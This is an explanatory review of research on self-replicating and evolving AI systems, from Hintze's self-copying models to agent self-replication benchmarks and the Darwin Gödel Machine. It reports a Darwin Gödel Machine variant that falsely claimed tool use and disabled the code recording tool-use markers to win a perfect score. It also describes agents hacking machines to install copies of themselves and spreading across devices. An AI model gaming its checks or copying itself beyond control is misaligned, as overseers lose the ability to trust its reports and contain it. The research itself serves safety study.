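For the first method, he relies on Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), who reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI agents can copy their own weights.

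### A genome that trains the next model

In the second method, the genome is the text of a Python program, and every generation trains a new model from scratch:

1. The environment, which Hintze calls the box, runs the genome. This produces a training program.
2. The training program builds a model with random weights and trains it to memorise the genome.
3. The box gives the trained model a fixed prompt and samples text from it.
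4. That text is the genome of an offspring, and the cycle starts again.

As in von Neumann's design, the cycle uses one description both as instructions and as data to copy. Mutations arise on their own because the model memorises its genome imperfectly and sampling sometimes produces a wrong character. A genome that trains its model better is therefore copied more accurately.

The first ancestor had a genome of 1,791 bytes and trained a model with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 60 offspring, of which 43 were exact copies. The mutations in the other 17 were all lethal. To test whether offspring inherit nonlethal mutations, he lengthened the genome with comments, which Python ignores. One offspring had a misspelled word in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of those.

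Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote this ancestor. Hintze asked other models to write one too and gave them an error report after each failure, for up to five rounds. Five of nine flagship models succeeded. Of the other four, one was unavailable, and a provider's content filter blocked the request to Opus 5.5 itself. Two of seven openly available models with 14 to 32 billion weights also succeeded, but none of the 18 models he ran locally did.

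### What the box supplies

These organisms depend heavily on the box, which runs their programs, provides the computing power for training and samples their offspring. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that networks trained to output their own weights are not true self-replicators, because they need outside machinery for copying and training. Hintze answers that no organism builds itself without help, and that viruses use their host's machinery.

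This is a reasonable defence of calling them replicators, because the box treats every genome alike and never edits one, whereas the program that breeds school timetables does all the copying and mutating itself. But the box's help limits what the experiments imply for other environments, since an ordinary computer does not prompt every model it stores and run the answer as a program.

For safety, organisms in the box have no network access and cannot read one another's directories. These restrictions also prevent an offspring from copying its parent's weight file to avoid training. Organisms that copied files would probably displace the others, and evolution would stop.

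Hintze is the only author. Opus 5.5 wrote the box and the experiment code and ran every experiment, and Hintze reviewed its work. A mistake that both missed could affect many of the results, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the experiments with its own code.

### Selection for better copying

The first ancestor already copied itself well, and its mutations were either lethal or harmless. To observe selection, Hintze needed an ancestor that copied itself poorly and could improve gradually. He used a genome with 48 comment lines, each containing a small calculation. Together, these calculations set the model's size, how fast it learned and when training stopped. A mutation in one of these lines could change a setting but not crash the program. The initial settings were so poor that only about 5.5% of offspring were exact copies.

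Each of 100 organisms received the same computing budget, B. It spent C on training its own model and R on each offspring, so its number of offspring was:

k = (B − C) / R, rounded down

Each organism could use B = 40 trillion arithmetic operations, and each offspring took R = 1 trillion. The ancestor's training took 15.6 trillion, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box pooled the offspring of all the organisms and drew 100 at random for the next generation, without scoring them. Fitness was therefore implicit, and a lineage did well if its training took few operations and its offspring could reproduce.

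Copy fidelity rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations. Assuming independent errors in a genome of 2,750 bytes, the error rate fell from about one per 950 bytes to one per 33,000. The population nearly died out early on, when for three generations only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms were viable. Two mutations account for the recovery. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two of the comment lines. The first made the model larger, and the second made it learn faster. All 88 viable organisms in the last generation had inherited both.

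This is good evidence that selection can improve a self-copying language model, though it comes from one population. The problem was also easy, because the ancestor's settings were deliberately bad and small changes could correct them. The organisms became better at copying but gained no new abilities.

In an earlier run from the same ancestor, Hintze selected on speed alone, choosing parents in proportion to 1/C. A mutant appeared that had lost its settings and barely trained its model. In generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

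Speed was a fitness function here, and it rewarded organisms for training less. Halving training time doubles an organism's expected number of offspring, so one that hardly trains can take nearly every place. With the fixed budget, the same mutant could have had at most 39 offspring, compared with the ancestor's 24. It could not have taken over in a single generation, and its sterile offspring would have had no descendants.

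### A task, a story and a hundred facts

Hintze next followed three single lineages. At every step he measured some of the current organism's offspring and continued with the best one that could reproduce. In one lineage, the genome included a table for controlling a simulated agent that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agent had four sensors with a blind spot between them. It could not always tell the two sizes apart from a single reading, so it also had two bits of memory. The table had 64 entries, one for each combination of sensor readings and memory, and each entry could take 12 values.

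The ancestor's table handled 47.5% of the 80 test trials correctly. The best possible table that doesn't use memory handles 77.5%. The lineage passed that level within 8 steps and reached 100% at step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor.

The box read the table directly from the genome and scored it, so the language model did not play the game. The model also gave the search no obvious advantage. Hintze ran 30 comparison lineages in which an ordinary program mutated the table, and they improved about as fast. The experiment shows that a self-copying model can carry and vary the solution to a task without losing its ability to reproduce.

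That depended on a mechanism in the ancestor that concentrated mutations in the table. During training, the mechanism replaced some of the table's entries at random, so the model learned to be uncertain about them and to copy everything else faithfully. An offspring's table differed from its parent's in about four entries. On average, 16 of 20 offspring were exact copies of their parent outside the table.

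The parts of the genome that did not affect selection gradually deteriorated, including parts of the copying code. By step 97, a mutation had left the mechanism for varying the table unable to write three of the 12 values. Another had doubled the resources some organisms needed to make a copy. Selection did not remove either change because it depended only on the table's score.

The second lineage carried 100 facts as questions and answers. Selection favoured accurate copying that used few resources, but it did not reward answering the questions. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly, down from 100 at the start.

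The third lineage carried a short story that had no function, under the same kind of selection. The resources needed to make a copy fell more than 20,000-fold, and the model lost its attention layer, the part that relates pieces of a text to each other. It could still reproduce, because copying a fixed text only requires producing the right character at each position. The story lost its title and some of its words, and shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. Hintze describes this as drift, but selection probably contributed, since a shorter story took fewer resources to copy.

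### Mutating the weights

Training a new model in every generation takes a lot of computation. In the next experiment, offspring inherited their parent's weights instead. The box sampled a program from each model, and that program copied the model's weight file and altered a few of the weights at random. The weights were now the genome, so a sampling error in the program was not passed on.

The ancestor had 10,761 weights, and its program included a table for the same block-catching task. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. An organism's chance of reproducing rose by 20% for each additional trial its table handled correctly.

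| Mutated weights per copy, on average | Viable organisms at the end | Mean accuracy at the end | Best accuracy of any population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75 of 100 populations died out | 57% | 65% |
| 0.32 | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| 0.11 | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| 0.03 | 75% | 57% | 68% |

The populations' accuracy rose slightly above the ancestor's 50% and then stalled. Meanwhile, the share of viable organisms fell from about 90%, and fell faster at higher mutation rates. Hintze identifies this as mutational meltdown. The table took up less than a third of the program and most of the rest was code for copying, so most mutations that changed the program damaged its ability to reproduce.

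Avida populations adapted best at about 4.6 mutations per genome, yet most of Hintze's populations died out at about one. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Avida's populations were 36 times as large, which slows mutational meltdown. Still, one weakness of Hintze's organisms is that changing a single weight can alter a brittle Python program in several places at once.

Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate avoided extinction by no longer mutating. In all twelve, nearly the same two-character change turned most of the line that altered the weights into a comment. The program then made exact copies, which had the same short-term advantage as the non-mutating organisms in Avida, but here the populations evolved the change themselves.

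Hintze then tried to prevent this by giving every exact copy a fitness of zero. All 80 populations in that test died out, some by meltdown and others because too few offspring differed from their parent. He leaves open whether a better design could avoid both outcomes. The lineage that solved the block-catching task suggests one approach, which is to direct mutations away from the copying code.

### Whether larger models tolerate mutation better

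These models were tiny, and random changes may do less damage to large ones. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) randomly changed the weights of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Changes that improved performance on a task were rare in the smallest models and became more common as model size increased. Most of the helpful changes improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others.

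Many of the helpful mutations may only shift which words a model prefers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) kept the weights fixed and added the same random adjustment to a model's output scores at every step. This recovered, and sometimes exceeded, the gains from mutating the weights.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) studied what happens as a model keeps improving. They repeatedly made 30 randomly altered versions of a model with 7 billion weights and scored them on Sudoku or arithmetic puzzles. At first, a good share of the versions beat their parent. Later almost none did, but the parent kept improving because an outside algorithm updated it with an average of the changes that favored those that had scored better. Taking a small step in the direction of the best single change also worked, but less well.

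Unless someone supplies such an algorithm, a lineage of self-copying models would have to rely on individual offspring that are already better than their parent. Dailey and colleagues found that smaller changes sometimes produced such offspring, but training with smaller changes progressed much more slowly. None of these three studies tested whether the altered models could still copy themselves, so they don't show whether large models would avoid the meltdown.

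A language model can also choose changes to its weights rather than make them at random. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its weights and to its graded answers on practice problems. The model chose edits and tested them, and its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller models in the same family failed. The one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

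Even the large model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions that Fan and colleagues report in most detail. Each session began from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another as mutations do in a lineage. But unlike Hintze's organisms, a model that tests its changes can discard the harmful ones before they reach any offspring.

### Teaching a child

The small models had learned little beyond their own genomes. Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion weights, to test whether a model with general knowledge can reproduce. Its developer, Alibaba, had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). No genome could hold that much text, and the model doesn't store it word for word. A child can therefore acquire its parent's knowledge only by learning from the parent's output.

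Qwen3-0.6B cannot write a working genome, so Hintze first trained it to produce one. When this genome runs, it collects text sampled from the parent and trains a child model from random initial weights. The child learns to match the parent's next-token probabilities and memorises the genome.

The child learned the genome much sooner than the rest. After training on 2 billion tokens, it produced 16 genomes in one test, of which 13 were viable and 11 were exact copies. It had acquired much less of its parent's knowledge:

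| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Success on easy programming problems | 81% | 39% |
| Success on medium programming problems | 64% | 14% |
| Success on hard programming problems | 34% | 0% |

On seven standard benchmarks, the child's margin over guessing was 36% of its parent's. In Hintze's preferred fit, this figure levels off at about 41% however long training continues, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so the ceiling is uncertain. The child had seen only about one token for every 18,000 in its parent's original training, so too little training may explain much of the gap.

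Making this child took about two days on an H200 graphics processor, which costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long, or three days on a high-end consumer card. A child trained on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days and, by Hintze's estimate, have about two thirds of its parent's knowledge. Training 100 such children on one consumer card would take about four and a half years. More hardware would shorten this, but copying the weight file would still cost far less and lose nothing.

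No lasting lineage emerged. A genome from a child trained on 800 million tokens produced a grandchild, but it specified only 100 million tokens of training for that grandchild. None of the grandchild's offspring were viable. A first-generation child trained on 100 million tokens had no viable offspring either, so too little training is a more likely cause than decline over generations.

There are reasons to expect such a decline. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats training on a parent's output as asexual inheritance with genetic drift, the random loss of variants from a finite population. If something makes up a share p of the possible samples, the chance that it appears at least once among n samples is about:

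1 − e^(−np)

Something that occurs on average once in 10,000 samples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a set of 10,000. If it doesn't appear, the child may not learn it, and later generations cannot recover it from the child. Rare abilities therefore tend to disappear first. Hintze's results fit this pattern: the child kept half of the facts its parent was most confident about but only a quarter of the others.

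Real data can slow the loss, though Hintze's child received none. In Gilestro's simplest model, adding ten real samples in each generation preserves about 95% of the original diversity, however much generated text the child also receives. Preserving a particular rare ability takes far more real data, because those samples must keep including examples of it.

Another practical obstacle is that the smallest model that wrote a working genome had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. So models small enough to copy by teaching cannot yet design the process themselves.

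### Copying and fine-tuning

The method Hintze did not test avoids several of these problems. A model would copy its weights exactly and then fine-tune the copy (train it a little further) on texts that the parent had inherited and changed. The copy would start with everything its parent knew, and the changed texts would supply variation. Each copy would need one short training run instead of training from scratch.

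Other researchers have built parts of this process. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own fine-tuning material. Training on this material raised its accuracy on questions about new passages from 33.5% to 47.0%. But repeated updates made the model worse at what it had learned earlier, so a lineage that fine-tuned in every generation might also gradually lose knowledge.

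*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) evolved populations of adapters, which are small sets of added weights that modify a larger model. Some adapters set programming problems and others solved them. Every ten training steps, the system replaced the weakest quarter with mutated or recombined versions of the best. On average, the evolved adapters scored 38.2 across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.1 for one trained alone. However, an outside program ranked, copied and mutated the adapters, and the underlying model's 7 billion weights never changed. The adapters were therefore more like candidate solutions in a genetic algorithm than like Avida's organisms, which copy themselves.

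Hintze knows of no system that inherits, mutates and selects the training texts themselves. He would call such a process "Lamarckian self-modification" instead of Darwinian evolution, because offspring would inherit what their parents had acquired. Godfrey-Smith's broader view allows for directed changes, so on that view a population of such models could still evolve by natural selection.

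## AI agents that copy or rewrite themselves

Hintze's models had to train their offspring from scratch because his box kept them from copying files. AI agents often work under looser limits. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that lets the model run commands and use files. If it can access its own weight file, it can copy itself much as a person would copy any other program. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a full copy includes the weights, the harness and the prompts, which are the model's written instructions.

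Some researchers test whether agents can copy themselves in this way. Others build agents that produce modified copies, which differ from their parent in weights, code or instructions.

### Early tests of self-copying

In 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues asked agents based on two openly available models to copy themselves. One model succeeded in 50% of its trials and the other in 90%. To succeed, an agent had to start a second working instance of itself, a fairly simple task that took about 30 steps of ordinary command-line work.

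An agent would have to do much more to copy itself in the outside world. The UK's AI Security Institute divided the problem into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on other computers, and keeping the copies running. Its benchmark, *RepliBench* (2025), has 86 tasks in 20 families. The five models tested could rent computers and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

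In 15 of the 20 families, the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten about 52% of the time. An agent that has to complete many steps in a row, perhaps without a second chance at some of them, needs to be much more reliable than that. AISI also warned that success on every component would not guarantee that a model could do the whole job.

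Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest category. They based this on two studies with conflicting findings. Their review covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about what agents could do by the end of 2026.

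### Tests in 2026

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Palisade Research, was the first study in which AI agents both broke into other computers and installed complete working copies of themselves there. It measures whether an agent can copy itself if it tries (capability), not whether it would try without being told to (propensity). The study cites earlier tests in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they were under pressure to keep a service running and had access to a cluster of servers.

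The researchers told their agents to replicate and aimed them at deliberately vulnerable machines. Model size is a further problem. A large model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and a security expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving that much data through a monitored network would probably attract attention.

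Smaller models avoid much of this problem. In experiments at Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman divided a model with 26 billion weights among 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second (as cited in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026), so a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

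In a separate test, agents had to spread through a simulated network of eight devices and set up a working model on each. Of the openly available models tested, only GLM-5.2 completed every step. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Much smaller models, with 30 billion weights or fewer, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

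Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the agents, the instructions told them to spread, and the target devices required no password. Telling an agent to spread is reasonable in a test of capability. The lack of passwords is a bigger limitation, because many real devices require them. Zhou and Freeman accept that this makes their results an upper bound and write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their forecast has the same limitation, since matching GLM-5.2 would only mean passing the simplified test.

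They expect such a replicator to spread slowly compared with computer worms, with the number of copies doubling every few days. If it doubled every three days and never ran out of vulnerable devices, one copy would become a million in two months. It would be difficult to stop because there would be no central computer to switch off.

Exact copies of an ordinary worm all behave the same way, so the worm fails wherever its code is incompatible with the device. A language model can work out what to do on an unfamiliar device. In one evaluation, a model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Copies with identical weights can therefore adjust to new surroundings without mutation or selection.

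They can also pass on what they have learned. When small models left notes for later copies of themselves, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights stayed the same but the notes changed between generations, so these were modified copies. The improvement does not require selection, because later copies can read the notes earlier copies left.

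### Helpers and descendants

Many agents start other agents as part of their normal work. For example, a coding agent may have one helper search a large program while another runs tests. The helpers report back and stop when the task is finished. They may be exact copies of the agent that started them, but they leave nothing behind that could evolve.

A copy counts as a descendant if it keeps running without its parent and can make further copies. One task in *RepliBench* tests for this by requiring an agent to deploy a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy to then do the same. This is similar to testing whether a digital organism's offspring are viable.

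Some cases fall in between. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to keep a service available by balancing load across running copies of a model. An automated process regularly shuts down some copies to free resources. If the agent starts replacements, it may only be doing its job, and the copies are still under the operator's control. They would become descendants in the full sense if they kept running and copying themselves after the operator no longer wanted them.

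That framework defines self-replication as deploying a complete replica, including the weights. Some agents could leave descendants without meeting this definition. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that agents like OpenClaw consist of a few small text files and an open-source framework that sends requests to a language model hosted elsewhere. Such an agent only has to copy the text files, which is far easier than stealing the weights of a leading model, but it depends on outside services, and the model's provider could cut it off. The post predicts that evolution could make such agents a growing problem once they start to spread. This is plausible because small changes to the text could change an agent's behavior and would pass to its copies, but the post describes a risk, not an observed population.

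### Server software that pays for its own copies

A copy on rented hardware lasts only as long as someone pays the rent. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, designed software that is meant to pay for itself. Each copy runs on a rented server, shares freely licensed videos over the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and has its own Bitcoin wallet. The software contains no AI model. Every 12 hours it goes through a fixed list of rules:

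1. If the server has less than two days of rent left, it sends its money to the richest other server in the fleet and lets its lease expire.
2. If it has less than 30 days left, it pays for more time.
3. If it can afford an offspring and still keep a reserve, it rents another server, installs the software there and hands over 40% of its spare money.
4. Otherwise it does nothing.

The size of the reserve depends on the only trait that varies, a number c that Dogariu and Pouwelse call caution. A server must keep enough money for 60 × (1 + c) days' rent. The first server has c = 0.5, so it must keep 90 days' rent. A server with R days' rent has 0.6R − 6 days' rent left after producing an offspring, so the first server needs 160 days' rent before it can reproduce. At the lowest permitted caution, 0.35, a server needs 145 days' rent, and at the highest, 0.9, it needs 200. Each offspring inherits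 its parent's caution with a small random change, and the software also moves it a fifth of the way back towards 0.5.

Dogariu and Pouwelse have tested the system only in simulation, with replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market. In one run, the first server received €10,000 and the fleet had no other income. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last server expired on day 153. In a second run, the fleet did have income and survived for 510 days, mostly with 40 to 80 servers.

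We can learn little from the second run about whether such a fleet could support itself. The simulation paid out ten times the servers' rent, partly because its Bitcoin network lost about half of the payments. It also stopped paying at 60 servers, since the researchers' workstation could not handle many more. Real servers would cost €98 each per 30 days, which would make the storage about ten times as expensive as a commercial service. The fleet would need customers willing to pay that much, and Dogariu and Pouwelse leave how to charge them to future work.

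The paper concludes that selection favoured low caution. After day 200, less cautious servers produced offspring about 50% faster while there was income, and they died slightly less often when there was none. Yet on day 450, servers in the highest of three caution bands made up 43% of the fleet, and those in the lowest made up 40%.

Much of this apparent contradiction comes from how Dogariu and Pouwelse drew the bands. The highest band starts at 0.504, just above the value towards which the software moves each offspring. Without selection, nearly half of the servers would be in that band and at most about a fifth in the lowest one. The least cautious servers were therefore about twice as common as mutation alone predicts. This supports the conclusion, but it could also be chance, because the result comes from a single fleet of a few dozen related servers.

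The fleet is less independent than its design suggests because every server checks a shared code repository once a minute and installs any new version. Whoever controls the repository can therefore change or stop all the servers.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the systems described so far, agents pass their own code to their offspring unchanged. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes that code. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

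Every agent in the system uses a language model whose weights never change. What evolves is the Python code around it, including its tools, its prompts and the order in which it works. An outside program runs the following cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains only one simple coding agent. Agents with high scores and few offspring have a better chance, but any agent in the archive can be picked.
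2. The parent receives a suggestion for an improvement, based on records of tasks it failed, and edits a copy of its own code.
3. The outside program scores the new agent on a benchmark of programming tasks.
4. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which tests coding in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure that made several attempts and chose among them. The first agent had only basic tools, which left plenty of room for improvement.

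Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out which parts of the system mattered. In the first, the original agent made all the edits, so improved agents could not use their new skills to improve their successors. The second had no archive, and each new agent was based on the latest one. Both versions did worse than the full system. The archive probably helped because it kept agents that were not the best at the time. The best agent's line of descent included agents that scored lower than their parents, as the line leading to EQU did in Avida.

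In another experiment, the team tried to correct a fault in the agents, which sometimes reported using a tool, for example to run tests, when they had not. The scoring code detected this using markers that the agents' software recorded whenever they used a tool. One variant got a perfect score without correcting the fault, because it disabled the measurement by removing the code that recorded the markers. Its instructions had said to leave the markers alone.

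Ofria's organisms behaved differently during a test, whereas this variant changed part of the measurement system. It could do so because the agent was able to edit the code that recorded the evidence. The researchers could find out what had happened because the archive kept each agent's code.

### Later systems

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score poorly predicted how well its descendants would do. Their system therefore chooses each parent by the results of all its descendants so far. This is closer to how biologists think about fitness, although an outside program still does the scoring.

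In *Hyperagents* (2026), Jenny Zhang and colleagues let agents change more of their own code than the Darwin Gödel Machine does. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to suggest improvements, and it relies on agents getting better at editing their own code as they get better at programming. Most other tasks don't improve this skill. An agent that becomes better at reviewing scientific papers, for example, may be no better at programming. A hyperagent can edit both its code for doing the task and its code for deciding how to improve. People still choose the tasks and decide how to score them.

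Higher scores can also mislead researchers about what such agents have gained. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) criticises researchers for relying on three signs of progress: the agent accumulates notes, skills or code, it behaves differently when it uses them, and its score goes up. All three can occur without the agent gaining an ability that later versions can build on. The paper uses Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row, because researchers can check whether a change in behaviour helps to win. When agents evolve, selection can act on anything that raises the score, but only real abilities will help them in an environment with a different score or none.

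AI companies already use their models to help build new ones. According to Scientific American, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that AI systems may soon be able to design and build their own successors with little human input. Those successors would be modified copies on a much larger scale, but the company decides which models have successors as long as it chooses which ones to train and release.

### Who copies and who selects

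Hintze points out that when researchers use a language model to evolve agents' code, the model produces the mutations but does not reproduce. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent's code passes from parent to offspring, and an outside program stores and runs it, as in the genetic algorithm that breeds school timetables. Unlike a timetable, an agent must itself edit the next agent's code, so a bad change can leave it unable to have offspring.

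| System | Who makes the copy | What varies | What offspring inherit | What decides which have offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper agents | The parent agent | Their instructions | Nothing that outlasts the task | They normally have none |
| Agents that copy their weights | The agent | Nothing | Weights and harness | Whether copying succeeds |
| Small models with notes | The agent, in a researcher's test | The notes | The same weights, and the notes | The test set-up |
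| Agents made of text files (predicted) | The agent | The text | The text, but not the model | Access to a model and a computer |
| Self-paying servers | The parent server | Caution | Software, money and caution | Whether they can afford it |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An outside program, with edits by the parent | The agent's code | The edited code | Mostly benchmark scores |
| Hyperagents | An outside program, with edits by the parent | The agent's code, including how it makes improvements | The edited code | Mostly task scores |

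The systems that researchers have built so far either copy themselves with little variation or vary widely under an outside program's control. Agents that copy themselves without an outside program pass on their weights unchanged, and the self-paying servers can vary only one number. The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents can change almost any part of their code, but they depend on an outside program to store them, run them and choose the next parent. Agents made of text files could vary freely and copy themselves without anyone directing them, but so far they are only a prediction.

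## Which lessons hold for AI agents that produce modified copies

People who expect self-copying AI agents to behave like the organisms in Tierra and Avida are arguing from precedent. In its simplest form, the argument is:

1. AI agents produce copies that differ from them, and later copies inherit the differences.
2. Some variants leave more copies than others for reasons that nobody chose.
3. The variants share resources, so one can gain at another's expense.
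4. Digital organisms under these conditions evolved parasites and got past rules meant to hold them back, so AI agents should too.

*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) correctly credits Tierra with establishing that "evolutionary dynamics are substrate-neutral", meaning that evolution does not depend on the material and can happen in a computer. But what evolves depends on the rules of the environment. Parasites evolved in Tierra, but no organism can become one in Avida's standard set-up, even though both systems run on the same kind of computer. These results therefore apply to AI agents only as far as the agents' environment resembles Tierra's or Avida's.

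Of the two predicted outcomes, parasitism needs access to another agent's means of copying, while evasion needs only a rule that forbids a trait without removing its advantage.

### Inherited differences

An agent's weights, instructions, notes and tools can vary separately. Copies of a weight file are normally exact, but the rest of an agent changes easily. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, describe a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one long run. They want regulators to examine the whole agent, not just its model, and to ask five questions:

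- Can it create new instances of itself?
- Do prompts, memories, tools, code or added weights persist from one instance to the next?
- Can it change them, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning?
- Does anything favour some variants, such as benchmarks, sales or success in evading removal?
- Can it reach browsers, cloud accounts, robots or other outside resources?

An agent would meet the conditions for evolution if all five answers were yes. Rana and Singh do not estimate how many agents in use would qualify.

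Software is easy to copy exactly, which weakens the argument, because a lineage of exact copies cannot evolve a way around a defence. But a language model could still try a different approach without any change to its weights, and exact copying does not slow the spread of an agent that was harmful from the start.

### Designed changes

Mutations in Tierra and Avida were blind, whereas an agent or its developer can choose a change because it seems likely to help. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, built a model to compare the two. Each individual takes one of two actions, and in any generation only one of the actions leads to offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest when the share f of its members taking that action equals p. Otherwise it loses growth in each generation:

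R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Almost all individuals start with f = 0.4, which was the best behaviour until p rose from 0.4 to 0.6. They now lose 0.081, or about 8% of their growth, per generation. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour.

| How the population adapts | Generations until the loss falls to 1% of its initial level |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
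| Selection, plus inherited learning that closes 10% of the gap per generation | 22 |
| The same, plus one self-made variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, keeping the best of ten variants | 3.9 |

Selection alone is slow mainly because the rare type needs about 114 generations to make up half the population.

The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. In the model, every variant an agent makes is a step towards the target, whereas real agents also make harmful changes, such as the edit that reduced one language model's accuracy to zero. But real agents may also have shortcuts the model leaves out. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that a language model could work out which function it lacks and add code for it from elsewhere, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

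Faster adaptation helps only if the test rewards the right behaviour. If a flawed test rewards f = 0.5 when 0.6 is best, the agents approach 0.5 just as quickly and their test results keep improving, but they go on losing 0.020 per generation. Making more variants only gets them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Lineages with the right behaviour will eventually outgrow them, if any are left, but the population's loss then shrinks by only about 4% per generation. If the test rewards 0.55, the loss shrinks by about 1% per generation, because selection against a smaller error is weaker.

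Designing the changes to copies, rather than leaving them to random mutation, makes agents less likely to stumble into exploiting one another, as long as the designer does not want that. The lesson about flawed scores applies more strongly, because a better search finds the flaws faster.

### Who decides which variants spread

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will shape AI in ways nobody intends. Companies under pressure will tend to adopt the systems that do the most for them, even if this gradually reduces human control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, calls a trait selfish if it expands AI's influence at the expense of humans. For example, an AI system might help people build successors that developers choose for their greater intelligence, but that are also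 harder to understand.

The main strength of this argument is that it holds even if no AI system copies itself or wants anything. It is also well documented that selection has unintended side effects. For example, when researchers bred programs by score, the programs filled up with code that did nothing. But this doesn't show that selection will produce selfish traits, because which traits spread depends on what developers and customers reward.

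In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich challenge that step. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection. But using a framework by Godfrey-Smith, they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents exert more control over it. They compare AI systems to domesticated animals. Breeders can look ahead and select for obedience, and even a ruthless market may reward obedience if customers want it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry adds that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception currently reduces a model's reproductive success, though this applies only to deception the companies notice.

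The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels replied in *PNAS* in April 2026. They object to the comparison with animals, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They argue that breeders selected animals for traits that left human control intact, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help the systems deceive people and escape. Boudry answers that decades of selection for playing strength have not made chess computers any harder to control.

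The chess example shows that a program can be skilled without having a motive to escape. It is a poor guide to whether coding agents could escape, because chess programs only play chess, while coding agents practise installing software and operating other computers, which are skills an agent needs to copy itself.

A replicator doesn't need a motive to spread. Tierra's parasites had none and spread because they copied themselves quickly. Simple exploitation like theirs can also evolve early. At Ray's usual mutation rates, the bit flip that produced the first parasite should occur within about 10 to 17 generations of a full soup. Boudry thinks a drive for dominance would have to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection, which may be right for such a complex trait.

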